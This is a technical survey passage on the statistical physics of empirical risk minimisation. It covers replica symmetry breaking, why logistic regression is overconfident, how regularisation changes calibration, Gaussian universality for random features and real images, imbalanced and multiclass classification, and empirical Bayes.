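When replica symmetry is broken, we can ask how low the training risk can go and how low a fast algorithm can push it. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Montanari and Zhou, 2026) addresses both questions for students that depend on a few projections of a Gaussian input.

For the global optimum they have a conjecture. With one projection and weights of unit length, the student maximises the average of $h(y,w\cdot x)$, where $h$ is minus the loss. The replica method gives the maximum as

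$$\sup_r\ \inf_{\mu,c}\left\{\mathbb E f\!\left(r^2,rG\right)+\frac1{2\alpha}\int_{r^2}^1\frac{dt}{c+\int_t^1\mu(s)\,ds}\right\}.$$

Here $r$ is the cosine of the angle between student and teacher, $G$ is the teacher's score, and the non-decreasing function $\mu$ encodes Parisi's hierarchy. The function $f$ also depends on the label. It solves a differential equation backwards in $t$ from

$$f(1,s)=\max_u\left[h(y,s+u)-\frac{u^2}{2c}\right],\qquad \partial_tf+\tfrac12\mu(t)(\partial_sf)^2+\tfrac12\partial_s^2f=0 .$$

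The starting value is minus a Moreau envelope, with $c$ in the role of $V$. If $\mu=0$, the equation averages the envelope over a Gaussian, and the formula reduces to the symmetric one. Montanari and Zhou conjecture a similar formula for several projections. They show that, for large enough $\alpha$, the symmetric solution is correct under conditions that include those of Montanari and Saeed, and that an efficient algorithm attains its training and test errors.

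Montanari and Zhou's main theorems concern a two-stage algorithm. The first stage is ordinary AMP, which settles at a weight vector with some overlap $r$ with the teacher and some squared length $q\le1$. The signal-to-noise ratio $r^2/(q-r^2)$ of this vector is at most the ratio that AMP achieves with full knowledge of how the data were generated. The second stage adds many small steps in new directions until the length is 1, and chooses the size of each step from the training scores so far. They prove which joint distributions of labels and training scores this procedure can produce, and compute the best training risk it can attain. They expect that no polynomial-time algorithm does better, but they do not attempt the matching impossibility result needed to prove it.

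The second stage lowers the training error, but its steps are orthogonal to the teacher. The test error depends only on $r$, so a student can fit the training data better by adding length in directions that carry no information about the teacher.

To see how much this costs, they let the labels be a weak signal plus noise, $y=\sqrt{\rm snr}\,\max(0,w_*\cdot x)+\text{noise}$, and train the student to maximise the correlation of $y$ with $\sigma(w\cdot x)$. They take $\alpha\to\infty$ and ${\rm snr}\to0$ with a fixed product. At a product of 4, their formulas give these cosines between student and teacher:

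| Student's activation $\sigma(z)$ | Two-stage ERM | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,z)$, as for the teacher | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| $z+\sqrt2\,(z^2-1)$ | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| $z+2\,(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$ | 0.32 | 0.76 |

With the right activation, ERM is close to optimal, much like tuned logistic regression on noiseless labels. With the wrong one, the gap in test error is large, and Montanari and Zhou find that it widens as the mismatched part of the activation grows. In the last row, the first stage ends at $q=0.41$, where the cosine is still 0.50. The remaining steps only fit noise and lower the cosine to 0.32. Projected gradient descent at $d=100$, averaged over 100 runs, gave nearly the same results as the two-stage formulas, so ordinary training appears to overfit in the same way.

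## Why is logistic regression overconfident, and what does regularisation do?

The proofs for convex losses cover logistic regression, so for Gaussian inputs the equations determine its confidence. The student from the earlier example (ten samples per weight, $\tau=0.5$, no penalty) has a norm of 4.63 and an angle of 17 degrees, for which the calibration formula gives $\Delta_{0.75}=+0.099$ and $\Delta_{0.9}=+0.118$. On average the student assigns probability 0.887 to its predicted label, but it is right 82.6% of the time.

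With infinite data, the student would point along the teacher with norm 3.53, and its error at 0.75 would be 0.017, because a logistic curve cannot quite match $\Phi$. Turning the student 17 degrees away from the teacher raises the error to the 0.055 found earlier, and then increasing its norm to 4.63 raises the error to 0.099. So most of the overconfidence comes from limited data, which distorts both the angle and the norm.

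### The right model with plenty of data

A common explanation of overconfidence is that the model has too many parameters. A large network can fit every training label and then lower its loss further by growing its weights. Bai and colleagues cite the well-known case of an image classifier with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. They then study a problem where this explanation cannot apply. The labels follow a logistic curve, the student is unpenalised logistic regression, and $n$ is much larger than $d$.

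Besides the positive sign at every $p$ between one half and one, their theorem gives the size of the calibration error when the ratio $d/n$ is small:

$$\Delta_p\approx C_p\,\frac dn,\qquad C_p>0 .$$

The proof expands the self-consistent equations around infinite data. For a teacher whose score $u$ has variance 1, the expansion of the overlaps is

$$m\approx1+A\,\frac dn,\qquad q-m^2\approx S\,\frac dn,$$

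$$S=\frac1{\mathbb E\,\sigma'(u)}\approx4.84,\qquad A=-\frac{\mathbb E[u\,\sigma''(u)]}{2\,\mathbb E[u^2\sigma'(u)]\;\mathbb E[\sigma'(u)]}\approx1.05 .$$

$S$ is the variance that the classical Fisher information formula gives for each weight, added up over all $d$ weights. $A$ is the stretch along the teacher. Putting both into the calibration formula, with $z=\mathrm{logit}(p)$, gives

$$C_p=z\,\sigma'(z)\,(A+S)-\tfrac12\,\sigma''(z)\,S .$$

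At $p=0.75$ this is 1.44. The stretch contributes 0.22, and the curvature term, which comes from the downward bend of the logistic curve above one half, contributes 0.23. The largest part, 1.00, comes from the scatter in the weights. An input can get a high score because the teacher would also score it highly, or because the random part of the student's weights happens to raise its score. High scores usually reflect both, so the true scores of these inputs are lower on average than the student's.

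$C_p$ is 0.69 at $p=0.6$ and 1.34 at $p=0.9$. Averaged over inputs, the calibration error is about $0.96\,d/n$, so with 100 samples per weight the student is overconfident by about one percentage point. An earlier bound, valid for any classifier, limited the size of the error to order $\sqrt{d/n}$ but did not give its sign. The linear formula is accurate only when $n/d$ is large. At four samples per weight it would give $\Delta_{0.75}=0.36$, which is impossible because the error of a student with positive overlap cannot exceed $p-\tfrac12=0.25$. At such small ratios one has to solve the full equations.

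Bai and colleagues computed the predicted curves and compared them with simulations at $d=100$ and $n$ of 10,000, 2000, 1000 and 400, using five data sets for each $n$. The predicted and average simulated curves were almost identical, and the student was overconfident at every $n$.

They also found that multi-class logistic regression was overconfident on real images, using five classes of CIFAR-10 with 25,000 training images of 3072 pixel values each. To check whether this happened because the logistic model was wrong for the data, they drew new random labels from the fitted classifier, which made the model correct by construction. When they trained again on these labels, the overconfidence got worse. The inputs are far from Gaussian, so this test supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence about its size.

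### Why classical theory sees no sign

In the classical limit $\sqrt n\,\Delta_p$ converges to a Gaussian centred on zero, so the error is equally likely to be positive or negative. This agrees with the theorem because the error has a random part and a bias that scale differently. Chance variation in the student's length along the teacher moves $\Delta_{0.75}$ by about $0.54/\sqrt n$ in either direction (again for a teacher score of variance 1), while the bias is $1.44\,d/n$. As $n$ grows with $d$ fixed, the bias vanishes faster and the random part dominates, but if $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, the random part vanishes and the bias stays.

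The two are equal when $d\approx0.38\sqrt n$, which is only about 38 weights for 10,000 samples. The bias therefore matters even in problems that most statisticians would consider clearly low-dimensional.

### Can a correct model be underconfident?

Bai and colleagues extended the theorem to other label curves $\sigma$ that rise from 0 to 1 and are symmetric about one half. The student is given the curve and minimises the matching convex loss, whose slope is $\sigma(z)$ minus the label (coded 0 or 1). The formula for $C_p$ has the same form, but $A$ and $S$ are different. They prove that $A+S$ is always positive for a unit-variance teacher score, so stretch and scatter together always contribute to overconfidence, and only the curvature term can counteract them.

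If $\sigma$ is concave at the score where it equals $p$, the student is overconfident at $p$ when $d/n$ is small enough. The logistic and probit curves are concave at all positive scores, so this holds for their students at every level above one half. Any curve that levels off at 1 must be concave somewhere, so no such curve can make its student underconfident everywhere.

Underconfidence needs a curve that bends upwards just above zero. It is guaranteed at $p$ if

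$$\mathbb E[u\,\sigma''(u)]>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma''(z)>2z\,\sigma'(z),$$

where $z$ is the score at which $\sigma(z)=p$. The first inequality makes $A$ negative, so the student comes out too short along the teacher. Bai and colleagues' example is

$$\sigma(z)=\frac12+\frac{z-\sin z}{4\pi}\qquad\text{for }|z|\le2\pi,$$

continued by 0 and 1 outside (plus a slight smoothing to satisfy the theorem). It is almost flat at zero, so labels near the boundary are close to coin flips. Its student is underconfident for $p$ between 0.5 and about 0.511, and the simulations show the effect in the same narrow range. The example settles the question of principle, but in practice overconfidence is the rule.

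### When the label curve is wrong

The law $C_p\,d/n$ implies that overconfidence disappears with enough data, but Clarté and colleagues found that this depends on the labels. They tracked $\Delta_{0.75}$ as $\alpha$ grew for unpenalised logistic regression on probit labels with $\tau=2$.

At small $\alpha$ the training data are separable and the weight norm diverges. Confidences other than 0 and 1 then occur only in a vanishingly thin strip around the student's boundary, where the student's score carries no information about the teacher's. Half of the inputs in this strip have label 1, so the calibration error at $p=0.75$ is $p-\tfrac12=0.25$. In the paper's plot, the error leaves this value at $\alpha\approx2.4$, a little above the exact separability threshold. It then falls as $\alpha$ grows, but levels off at about 0.0011 instead of zero.

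The simulation behind the plot used $d=300$ and ten test sets of 100,000 inputs. For each fitted student, it averaged the oracle probability over the test inputs with a reported probability in a narrow band above 0.75, then subtracted that average from 0.75. The results lie on the theoretical curve.

The remainder comes from fitting a logistic curve to probit labels. With infinite data the student points along the teacher, its norm tends to a limit $m_\infty$, and the error becomes

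$$\Delta_p\to p-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{\tau\,m_\infty}\right).$$

The limit $m_\infty$ is 3.53 at $\tau=0.5$ and about 0.82 at $\tau=2$, which gives these errors:

| Confidence $p$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +0.017 | +0.001 |
| 0.90 | +0.007 | −0.010 |
| 0.99 | −0.005 | −0.007 |

The student is overconfident below a certain confidence level and underconfident above it. This level is 0.937 for $\tau=0.5$ and about 0.78 for $\tau=2$. For $\tau=2$, the calibration error at 0.75 is only 0.0011, partly because 0.75 happens to be close to 0.78. At 0.9 the error is about ten times as large, though fewer than 1% of inputs get a confidence that extreme at this noise level.

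Clarté and colleagues repeated the calculation with logistic labels for $\alpha$ between 10 and 10,000. The error then fell as a power of $\alpha$ with an exponent very close to −1 at all three levels in the table, as Bai and colleagues' theorem requires. Real labels follow neither curve exactly, so it is more realistic to expect a small error that remains however much data is used.

### What the penalty does

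Increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the student's norm, which eventually turns overconfidence into underconfidence. At $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, the norm falls from 4.63 at $\lambda=0$ towards zero as $\lambda\to\infty$. The angle changes far less. For very large $\lambda$, the student has the same direction as Hebb's rule and a test error of 19.5%, compared with 17.4% without a penalty. The norm needed for calibration at 0.75 therefore only moves from 2.7 to 2.3 over the whole range of penalties, so the actual norm must cross it.

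Clarté and colleagues plotted the calibration error $\Delta_p$ against $\lambda$ at $\alpha=5$ for three noise levels. The $\lambda$ at which the error is zero was nearly the same for $p=0.6$ and $p=0.9$, so one penalty can come close to calibrating the student at all confidence levels. As $\lambda$ grows, $\Delta_p$ tends to $p-1$. The student's probabilities are then near one half for almost every input, and the rare input that gets 0.75 is almost certain to have label 1.

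For logistic labels and a lot of data, the penalty fits into the earlier expansion. It adds $-6.93\lambda/\alpha$ to $m$ and leaves the scatter unchanged at leading order, so

$$\Delta_{0.75}\approx\frac{1.44-1.43\lambda}{\alpha},\qquad \Delta_{0.9}\approx\frac{1.34-1.37\lambda}{\alpha}.$$

A penalty $\lambda$ near 1 cancels the error at both levels. With plenty of data, the penalty affects almost nothing but the length of the weight vector. It barely changes the angle, since $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the cosine of the angle, depends on $\lambda$ only at order $1/\alpha^3$.

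The value 1 is also the penalty that corresponds to the teacher's true prior, and in this expansion the $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss tends to 1. With less data the two values differ. For logistic labels, the $\lambda=1$ student is the most probable weight vector under the correct posterior. Clarté and colleagues found that it was overconfident and had higher test error and expected calibration error than students with tuned penalties, which were all above 1. The posterior mean is overconfident in the same way when its predictions are not averaged over the posterior.

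### Tuning for error or for loss

In practice people choose $\lambda$ on held-out data, taking either the value with the lowest 0/1 error, $\lambda_{\rm error}$, or the value with the lowest logistic loss, $\lambda_{\rm loss}$. The first gives the student with the smallest angle to the teacher, whatever the student's length. The same holds for other ways of shrinking the weights. *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) studies a method that pulls the training labels towards one half. Once the intercept is optimised, the strength of this pull that minimises classification error also maximises the squared correlation between the student's score and the true score.

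The loss also depends on the length. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into a calibration error and a *refinement error*, the loss that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the student's probabilities. When the inputs form two Gaussian clouds, one per class, refinement depends only on alignment, while calibration requires the length to match the alignment, which training does not enforce. The paper proves that in this setting different values of $\lambda$ minimise the two errors, so the value with the lowest loss is a compromise between them.

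Suppose the student at $\lambda_{\rm error}$ is too long. Its angle to the teacher is smallest there, so raising $\lambda$ slightly barely changes the angle but brings the length closer to the right value. The loss keeps falling until the harm from the growing angle balances the gain from the better length. So $\lambda_{\rm loss}$ is larger than $\lambda_{\rm error}$, and the student it gives is still a little too long on average.

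The results of Clarté and colleagues mostly fit this picture. At $\tau=0.5$ the two penalties give test errors that differ by about 0.0001, but at $p=0.75$ the student tuned for loss is much less overconfident over most of the range they examined. At larger $\alpha$ and $\tau$ the order reverses. At small $\alpha$ the student tuned for loss is mildly underconfident at $p=0.75$. This underconfidence probably arises because a student with little data has small scores, so 0.75 lies in the tail of its predictions, where $\Phi$ rises faster than the logistic curve.

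### Is the better-calibrated student more trustworthy?

Clarté and colleagues also computed the variance of the Bayes-optimal probability among inputs given a confidence of 0.75. The student tuned for loss had the larger variance, even where it was better calibrated. They conclude that its probabilities for individual inputs are not necessarily better.

The variance of the Bayes-optimal score at fixed confidence is $q_{\rm bo}-r^2$. Since $\lambda_{\rm error}$ maximises $r$, every other penalty gives a larger variance, regardless of its effect on calibration.

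The mean squared distance between the student's probabilities and the Bayes-optimal ones is the average of $\Delta_p^2$ plus the average variance at fixed confidence. At $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, without a penalty, the first term is about 0.0056 and the second is below 0.001, so most of the distance comes from miscalibration. A rise of 0.0001 in test error adds about 0.00007 to the second term, but removing a calibration error of 0.01 lowers the first term by more than that. In this example, the student tuned for loss is therefore the better choice for individual inputs too, as long as it removes at least that much calibration error.

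Better calibration can also come with a higher test error. Training with an extremely large penalty and then rescaling the scores, one of the corrections examined in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023), would give a student that is almost perfectly calibrated but has a test error of 19.5%. On calibration error alone, this student would rank above the one that has a test error of 17.4% and is overconfident by ten points. On test loss after the same rescaling, it would rank below that student, because the loss still includes the refinement error.

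## Do the predictions hold for data that are not Gaussian?

Real inputs are not Gaussian vectors, but the calculation depends on them only through the scores that the teacher and the student give them. Each score is a weighted sum of many coordinates, and the central limit theorem makes such a sum nearly Gaussian when no single term dominates and the terms depend on each other only weakly.

The central limit theorem also applies to the score $\omega$ that a training example gets from a student trained on the other examples. Adding the example raises the minimal risk by about the Moreau envelope $\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)$, so replacing its input with a Gaussian one with the same mean and covariance barely changes the risk. The theorem does not cover the final training scores, which are not Gaussian even when the data are, because the proximal step moves each one from $\omega$ towards its label.

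Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, turned this idea into a proof by swapping all $n$ inputs one at a time and bounding the total change. Their proof needs a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex penalty. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, removed the convexity assumption. They gradually rotate all the inputs into Gaussian ones and follow a smoothed version of the minimal risk, so they do not need to know how far the minimiser moves.

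Their theorem requires the minimiser to be a weight vector whose scores on new inputs are nearly Gaussian. This condition is essential, and they give a case where it fails. Every coordinate of the input is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss vanishes when the score is $\pm1$. A student that puts all its weight on one coordinate then has zero loss on every example, whereas for Gaussian inputs and enough samples the minimal loss stays above a positive constant.

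### The random features model

The best-studied non-Gaussian inputs come from a *random features model*, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. Only the second layer, a linear classifier, learns. Let $c$ be a raw input with $D$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and keep $d$ for the number of trained weights. The classifier's inputs are

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\eta(f_i\cdot c),\qquad i=1,\dots,d,$$

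where $\eta$ is a nonlinear activation function and each $f_i$ is a random vector with entries of variance $1/D$. The teacher sees the raw input, with score $u=w_*\cdot c/\sqrt D$. All three numbers $n$, $d$ and $D$ grow in proportion.

The *Gaussian equivalence principle* says that the classifier has the same training and test errors if we replace each feature by a linear function plus noise:

$$\eta(f_i\cdot c)\;\longrightarrow\;\mu_1\,f_i\cdot c+\mu_\star z_i,\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb E[z\,\eta(z)],\quad \mu_\star^2=\mathbb E[\eta(z)^2]-\mu_1^2 .$$

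Here $z$ and the $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussians, and $\eta$ has mean zero. For $\eta=\mathrm{sign}$, $\mu_1=0.80$ and $\mu_\star=0.60$.

The noise replaces the nonlinear part of the feature, which is actually a deterministic function of $c$. This works because two random directions $f_i$ and $f_j$ have an inner product of only about $1/\sqrt D$. When $\eta$ is odd, the nonlinear parts of the two features have a correlation of order $(1/\sqrt D)^3 = D^{-3/2}$, which is too weak to affect the covariance matrix in the limit.

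In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) used the replica method to derive the errors for general losses, assuming Gaussian equivalence. Hu and Lu then proved the equivalence for odd activations with bounded derivatives and a Gaussian first layer. Saeed and Montanari extended the result to non-convex losses and to neural tangent features, which come from linearising a two-layer network around its random starting weights.

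### What changes in the equations

The features have covariance $\Omega/d$, with

$$\Omega=\mu_1^2FF^\top+\mu_\star^2 I,$$

where $F$ is the $d\times D$ matrix with rows $f_i$. Let $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\Omega$. As for any correlated inputs, $q$ is now the variance of the student's score and $m$ its covariance with the teacher's score, and the equations for $\hat V$, $\hat m$ and $\hat q$ stay the same. The other three become sums over the spectrum:

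$$V=\frac1d\sum_i\frac{\omega_i}{\lambda+\hat V\omega_i},\qquad
m=\frac{\hat m}{d}\sum_i\frac{b_i^2}{\lambda+\hat V\omega_i},\qquad
q=\frac1d\sum_i\frac{\omega_i(\hat m^2b_i^2+\hat q\,\omega_i)}{(\lambda+\hat V\omega_i)^2}.$$

The number $b_i$ is $d$ times the covariance between the teacher's score and the input along the $i$-th eigenvector. For a Gaussian teacher, $b_i^2$ averages $(d/D)(\omega_i-\mu_\star^2)$, so directions that contain only noise contribute nothing to $m$. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues proved equations of this form for any covariances and any convex loss with a squared-norm penalty in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021).

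The formulas for the test error and the calibration error still hold with the new $m$ and $q$. But the features no longer determine the teacher's score. Its best linear prediction from the features leaves a remainder with variance

$$\tau_{\rm add}^2=\frac1D\operatorname{tr}\left(I+\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_\star^2}F^\top F\right)^{-1}.$$

The remainder is Gaussian and independent of the features in the equivalent model, so it acts as extra label noise. A student can do no better than one whose teacher has noise variance $\tau^2+\tau_{\rm add}^2$. (Clarté and colleagues, who use this description for calibration, print $\tau_{\rm add}^2$ with an average over the $d$ eigenvalues of $FF^\top$. The average has to run over the $D$ input directions; otherwise the noise would grow as we add features.)

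For a Gaussian first layer, the Marchenko-Pastur law makes $\tau_{\rm add}^2$ the positive root $t$ of

$$t^2+\left(r+\frac dD-1\right)t-r=0,\qquad r=\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}.$$

With noiseless labels and unlimited training data, the test error is then $\arcsin(\tau_{\rm add})/\pi$. The table below shows the results for sign activations. Its last two columns are for a first layer whose weight matrix has orthogonal columns, where $\tau_{\rm add}^2=r/(r+d/D)$.

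| Features per input dimension, $d/D$ | $\tau_{\rm add}^2$, Gaussian | Lowest error | $\tau_{\rm add}^2$, orthogonal | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | 25.7% | 0.363 | 20.6% |
| 2 | 0.304 | 18.6% | 0.222 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 0.122 | 11.3% | 0.102 | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.059 | 7.8% | 0.054 | 7.5% |

Gerace and colleagues likewise found that orthogonal features, including deterministic ones such as Hadamard matrices, outperform Gaussian ones. Only the spectrum matters, and orthogonal features spread their capacity evenly over the input directions. With ten features per input dimension and the error function as activation, the formula gives a lowest error of 3.25%, which matches the value at which they report that the error of the tuned square loss levels off.

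The equivalence also implies that a random-features network in this regime can learn only a linear function of its raw input, however wide it is, because the nonlinear part of each feature acts as noise to the classifier. Training the first layer can remove this limit. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which a single large enough gradient step on the first layer lets the network outperform every linear function. After such a step the features share a common direction, and the plain equivalence fails. One can instead use a conditional version, holding the input's projection on that direction fixed, treating the rest as Gaussian, and doing the replica calculation for each value of the projection.

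### Real images

Loureiro and colleagues applied the equations to image data sets. They estimated $\Omega$ and the covariance between features and labels from all 70,000 images, then solved for the errors at each $n$. For ridge regression, the predicted mean squared errors closely matched simulations. This held on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, for raw pixels, random features and a wavelet-based transform. It also held on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) for features from a trained three-layer network. The match worsened when $n$ approached the size of the full data set, because the model assumes a linear teacher that the student can eventually reproduce, and real labels have no such teacher.

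The same recipe failed for classification of real images. On Fashion-MNIST, it predicted a classifier's squared error correctly but its 0/1 error incorrectly. For logistic regression separating animals from other objects in grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs, the predicted error and training loss were both wrong, and the tails of the student's scores differed visibly from the Gaussian prediction. This failure matters for calibration, which depends on how often each label occurs at each score, and two moments are not enough to determine that. The theory did work for logistic regression on artificial images from a generative network trained on CIFAR-10, with labels from another network.

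*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of the images from that of the labels by passing real images through random features and generating the labels with a random teacher. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, logistic regression then matched the curves predicted for Gaussian data, and the data stopped being separable at the predicted $\alpha$. Without a penalty, the curves did not depend on the covariance of the inputs. An invertible linear map of the inputs does not change the scores of an unpenalised fit, so we can always transform to uncorrelated inputs.

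They also prove that clustered data behave like a single Gaussian cloud when the label rule and the loss are symmetric under a change of sign, the clusters share one covariance, and the teacher is uncorrelated with the cluster centres. The centres then have no effect, because putting weight on them does not improve the student.

The result fails when the covariances are unequal. Pesce and colleagues ran least squares without random features on raw CIFAR-10 pixels and on two structured transforms of them. The training error still matched the Gaussian prediction, but the test error did not. The match in training error is weak evidence for the theory, because an unpenalised fit of $d$ weights to $n$ samples removes a fraction $d/n$ of the label noise whatever the inputs are.

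A simple case shows how the test error can go wrong. Multiply each Gaussian input by its own random factor $\sqrt h$, with $\mathbb E[h]=1$, so that the covariance stays the same. A score is then Gaussian for given $h$, but overall its tails are heavier. For least squares, the equation for $V$ becomes

$$\frac1V=\lambda+\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\frac{h}{1+hV}\right].$$

Let $h$ be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, with $\alpha=2$ and $\lambda=0$. Then $V=5/3$, while Gaussian data with the same covariance give $V=1$. In linear regression with independent noise, $V$ is the mean squared error of each weight per unit of noise variance, so the Gaussian formula understates that error by 40%. Differences in contrast between photographs have a similar effect on raw pixels, but nobody has shown that they explain the mismatch on CIFAR-10.

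### Labels that follow the clusters

In most real tasks, unlike with a random teacher, the labels depend on the clusters. Pesce and colleagues tested the effect of this dependence with two clusters centred at $\pm\mu$, at $d=500$, $\alpha=1.2$ and $\lambda=0.7$, by gradually turning the teacher towards $\mu$. Even a small correlation between the teacher and $\mu$ made the single-Gaussian prediction of the training error fail, for both ridge and logistic regression. Equations for a Gaussian mixture matched the simulations.

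For mixture data, the predictions assume that each class is Gaussian. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) supports this assumption for ERM and posterior sampling, with data that include random features and images from generative networks.

Calibration is simpler here than with a probit teacher. Suppose that inputs of class $y=\pm1$ are Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and identity covariance, and that a fraction $\pi_+$ of inputs belongs to class $+1$. A student with weights $\hat w$ and intercept $w_0$ gives class $y$ a Gaussian score with mean $ym+w_0$ and variance $q$, where $m=\hat w\cdot\mu$ and $q=\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$. Bayes' rule then gives

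$$\Delta_p=p-\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_+}{1-\pi_+}+\frac{2m}{q}\big(\mathrm{logit}(p)-w_0\big)\right).$$

With balanced classes and $w_0=0$, the student is calibrated at every level if $q=2m$ and overconfident at every level if $q>2m$.

When classes are imbalanced, the error rates differ between them. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) studies the maximum-margin classifier for this mixture, which maximises the margin $\kappa$, the smallest value of $y(\hat w\cdot x+w_0)$ over the training set, with $\hat w$ of length 1. Test scores are Gaussian in each class. Training scores have the same distribution, except that every example that would fall short of the margin lies exactly on it.

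Their example has $n=10{,}000$, $d=4000$, $\lVert\mu\rVert=1.75$ and a minority class with 15% of the data. The budget condition from the separability threshold determines the solution. If $\rho$ is the cosine between $\hat w$ and $\mu$, the mean squared correction to the training scores can be at most $(1-\rho^2)/\alpha$. Maximising $\kappa$ under this condition gives $\rho=0.72$, $w_0=-0.60$ and $\kappa=0.94$, and these results:

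| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples pinned to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Test error within the class | 25% | 3% |
| Share of predictions of this class that are right | 81% | 96% |

The difference comes from the free intercept, which forces the corrections of the two classes to add up to the same total at the optimum. The majority has almost six times as many examples as the minority, so each minority example gets a larger correction on average.

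The weight vector of logistic regression with a vanishing penalty points in the same direction as this classifier's, but its norm diverges, so the model assigns a probability near 1 to almost every prediction. It is therefore overconfident by about 19 percentage points when it predicts the minority class and by 4 when it predicts the majority class.

Lyu and colleagues recommend *margin rebalancing*, which requires a larger margin for minority examples. For separable data, this changes only the intercept. Setting the intercept to zero here would give both classes a test error of 10.3% but raise the overall error from 6.4% to 10.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to miss a minority case.

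They also checked the shape of the training scores on three real data sets: gene-expression profiles of single cells (953 samples, 2000 genes), CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained image network (555 samples, 512 features) and film reviews encoded by the language model BERT (6377 samples, 768 features). In each case two Gaussian curves, cut off at the margins, fitted the training scores well. This result is more favourable to the theory than the CIFAR-10 result of Loureiro and colleagues, although the check was of a fitted shape, not of an error predicted in advance.

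### Several classes

With $k$ classes, the student has a weight vector for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. An input then has $k$ teacher scores and $k$ student scores, all jointly Gaussian, and the overlaps become matrices:

$$m=\frac1d\hat W^\top W_*,\qquad q=\frac1d\hat W^\top\hat W,$$

where the columns of $\hat W$ and $W_*$ are the weight vectors. $V$ and the three conjugates become matrices too. The proximal step now moves a whole vector of scores:

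$$\mathcal P_V(y,\omega)=\arg\min_{z\in\mathbb R^k}\left[\ell(y,z)+\tfrac12(z-\omega)^\top V^{-1}(z-\omega)\right].$$

This matters because training on one example changes its scores for all classes together. With the cross-entropy loss, raising the correct class's score lowers the gradient on the scores of all the other classes.

Adding the same vector to every class's weights does not change the predictions, so Cornacchia and colleagues reduce the matrices to size $(k-1)\times(k-1)$. They proved the equations for convex losses with a strongly convex penalty by analysing a matrix version of AMP. The integrals also have $k-1$ dimensions, so they are easy to compute numerically for three classes but hard for a thousand.

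The problem is simpler when the classes are interchangeable. Permuting them then leaves the solution unchanged, so each matrix acts as multiplication by a single number on the $k-1$ directions that affect the predictions. Each matrix therefore has one unknown, as in the binary case. With unequal classes, we need all the entries and must specify which class a calibration error refers to.

### How large is large enough?

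Simulations agree with the high-dimensional limit even at small sizes. For logistic regression on random features, Gerace and colleagues could not distinguish the theory from simulations with either the real features or their Gaussian replacements at $D=200$ and $n=600$. Hu and Lu found close agreement at the same size, averaged over 100 trials. Saeed and Montanari found excellent agreement between real and Gaussian features for a non-convex loss with only 200 samples. For regression with additional data on the target's gradients, the replica predictions of Fisher and colleagues matched the mean of 1000 runs at $D=100$.

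The theorems guarantee much less than the simulations suggest. Hu and Lu's bound on the probability of a discrepancy shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, but nobody has evaluated its constants. The bound therefore gives little assurance at $d=200$, and the case for using the formulas at such sizes rests on the simulations.

Most of these comparisons average over many training sets, but a user has only one. For logistic labels and plentiful data, the chance variation in $\Delta_{0.75}$ found earlier is about 0.022 for a single fit at $n=600$ and a tenth of that for the average over 100 fits.

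## Are empirical Bayes and Laplace classifiers better calibrated?

Empirical Bayes averages over an assumed posterior and picks $\lambda$ by maximising the evidence. The Laplace approximation takes less computation and instead uses a Gaussian centred on the weights that ordinary training finds. The replica equations predict the calibration of both.

### Equations for an assumed posterior

The derivation of the six equations never needed the student's model to be right. For empirical Bayes, $\beta=1$ and the student's factor is $\sigma(yz)$. For label $+1$, the function $g$ is then the slope of $\log\sigma_V(\omega)$, where

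$$\sigma_V(\omega)=\int\sigma(z)\,\mathcal N(z\mid\omega,V)\,dz$$

is the logistic curve averaged over a Gaussian of variance $V$. The teacher's factor $Z_0$ still contains the true curve $\Phi$.

The Nishimori identity no longer holds, because a draw from the wrong posterior does not have the teacher's distribution. So $m$, $q$ and $V$ are three separate unknowns. At $\alpha=10$ and $\tau=0.5$, with $\lambda$ chosen by the rule below, a numerical solution gives $m\approx3.24$, $q\approx11.5$ and $V\approx1.06$, while the true posterior has $m=q=0.915$ and $V=0.085$.

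Most of this gap comes from a difference in the scale of the weights. Since $\sigma(z)\approx\Phi(0.627z)$, a logistic student with weights $w$ predicts almost the same as a probit student with weights $0.627\,\tau w$. If this approximation were exact, a prior with $\lambda=(0.627\,\tau)^2\approx0.098$ would make the assumed posterior a rescaled copy of the true one.

No complete proof covers these formulas, so Clarté and colleagues' paper on double descent defines the performance of empirical Bayes as that of AMP with the assumed prior and likelihood. State evolution tracks AMP's performance rigorously. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) has since proved a replica-symmetric formula for the free entropy of posteriors, including a logistic case, when $\alpha$ is below a certain constant.

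### Choosing the prior by the evidence

The evidence is $(\lambda/2\pi)^{d/2}Z_1$, so its logarithm per weight is the free entropy plus a simple term:

$$\frac1d\log(\text{evidence})\;\to\;\phi(\lambda)+\frac12\log\frac{\lambda}{2\pi}.$$

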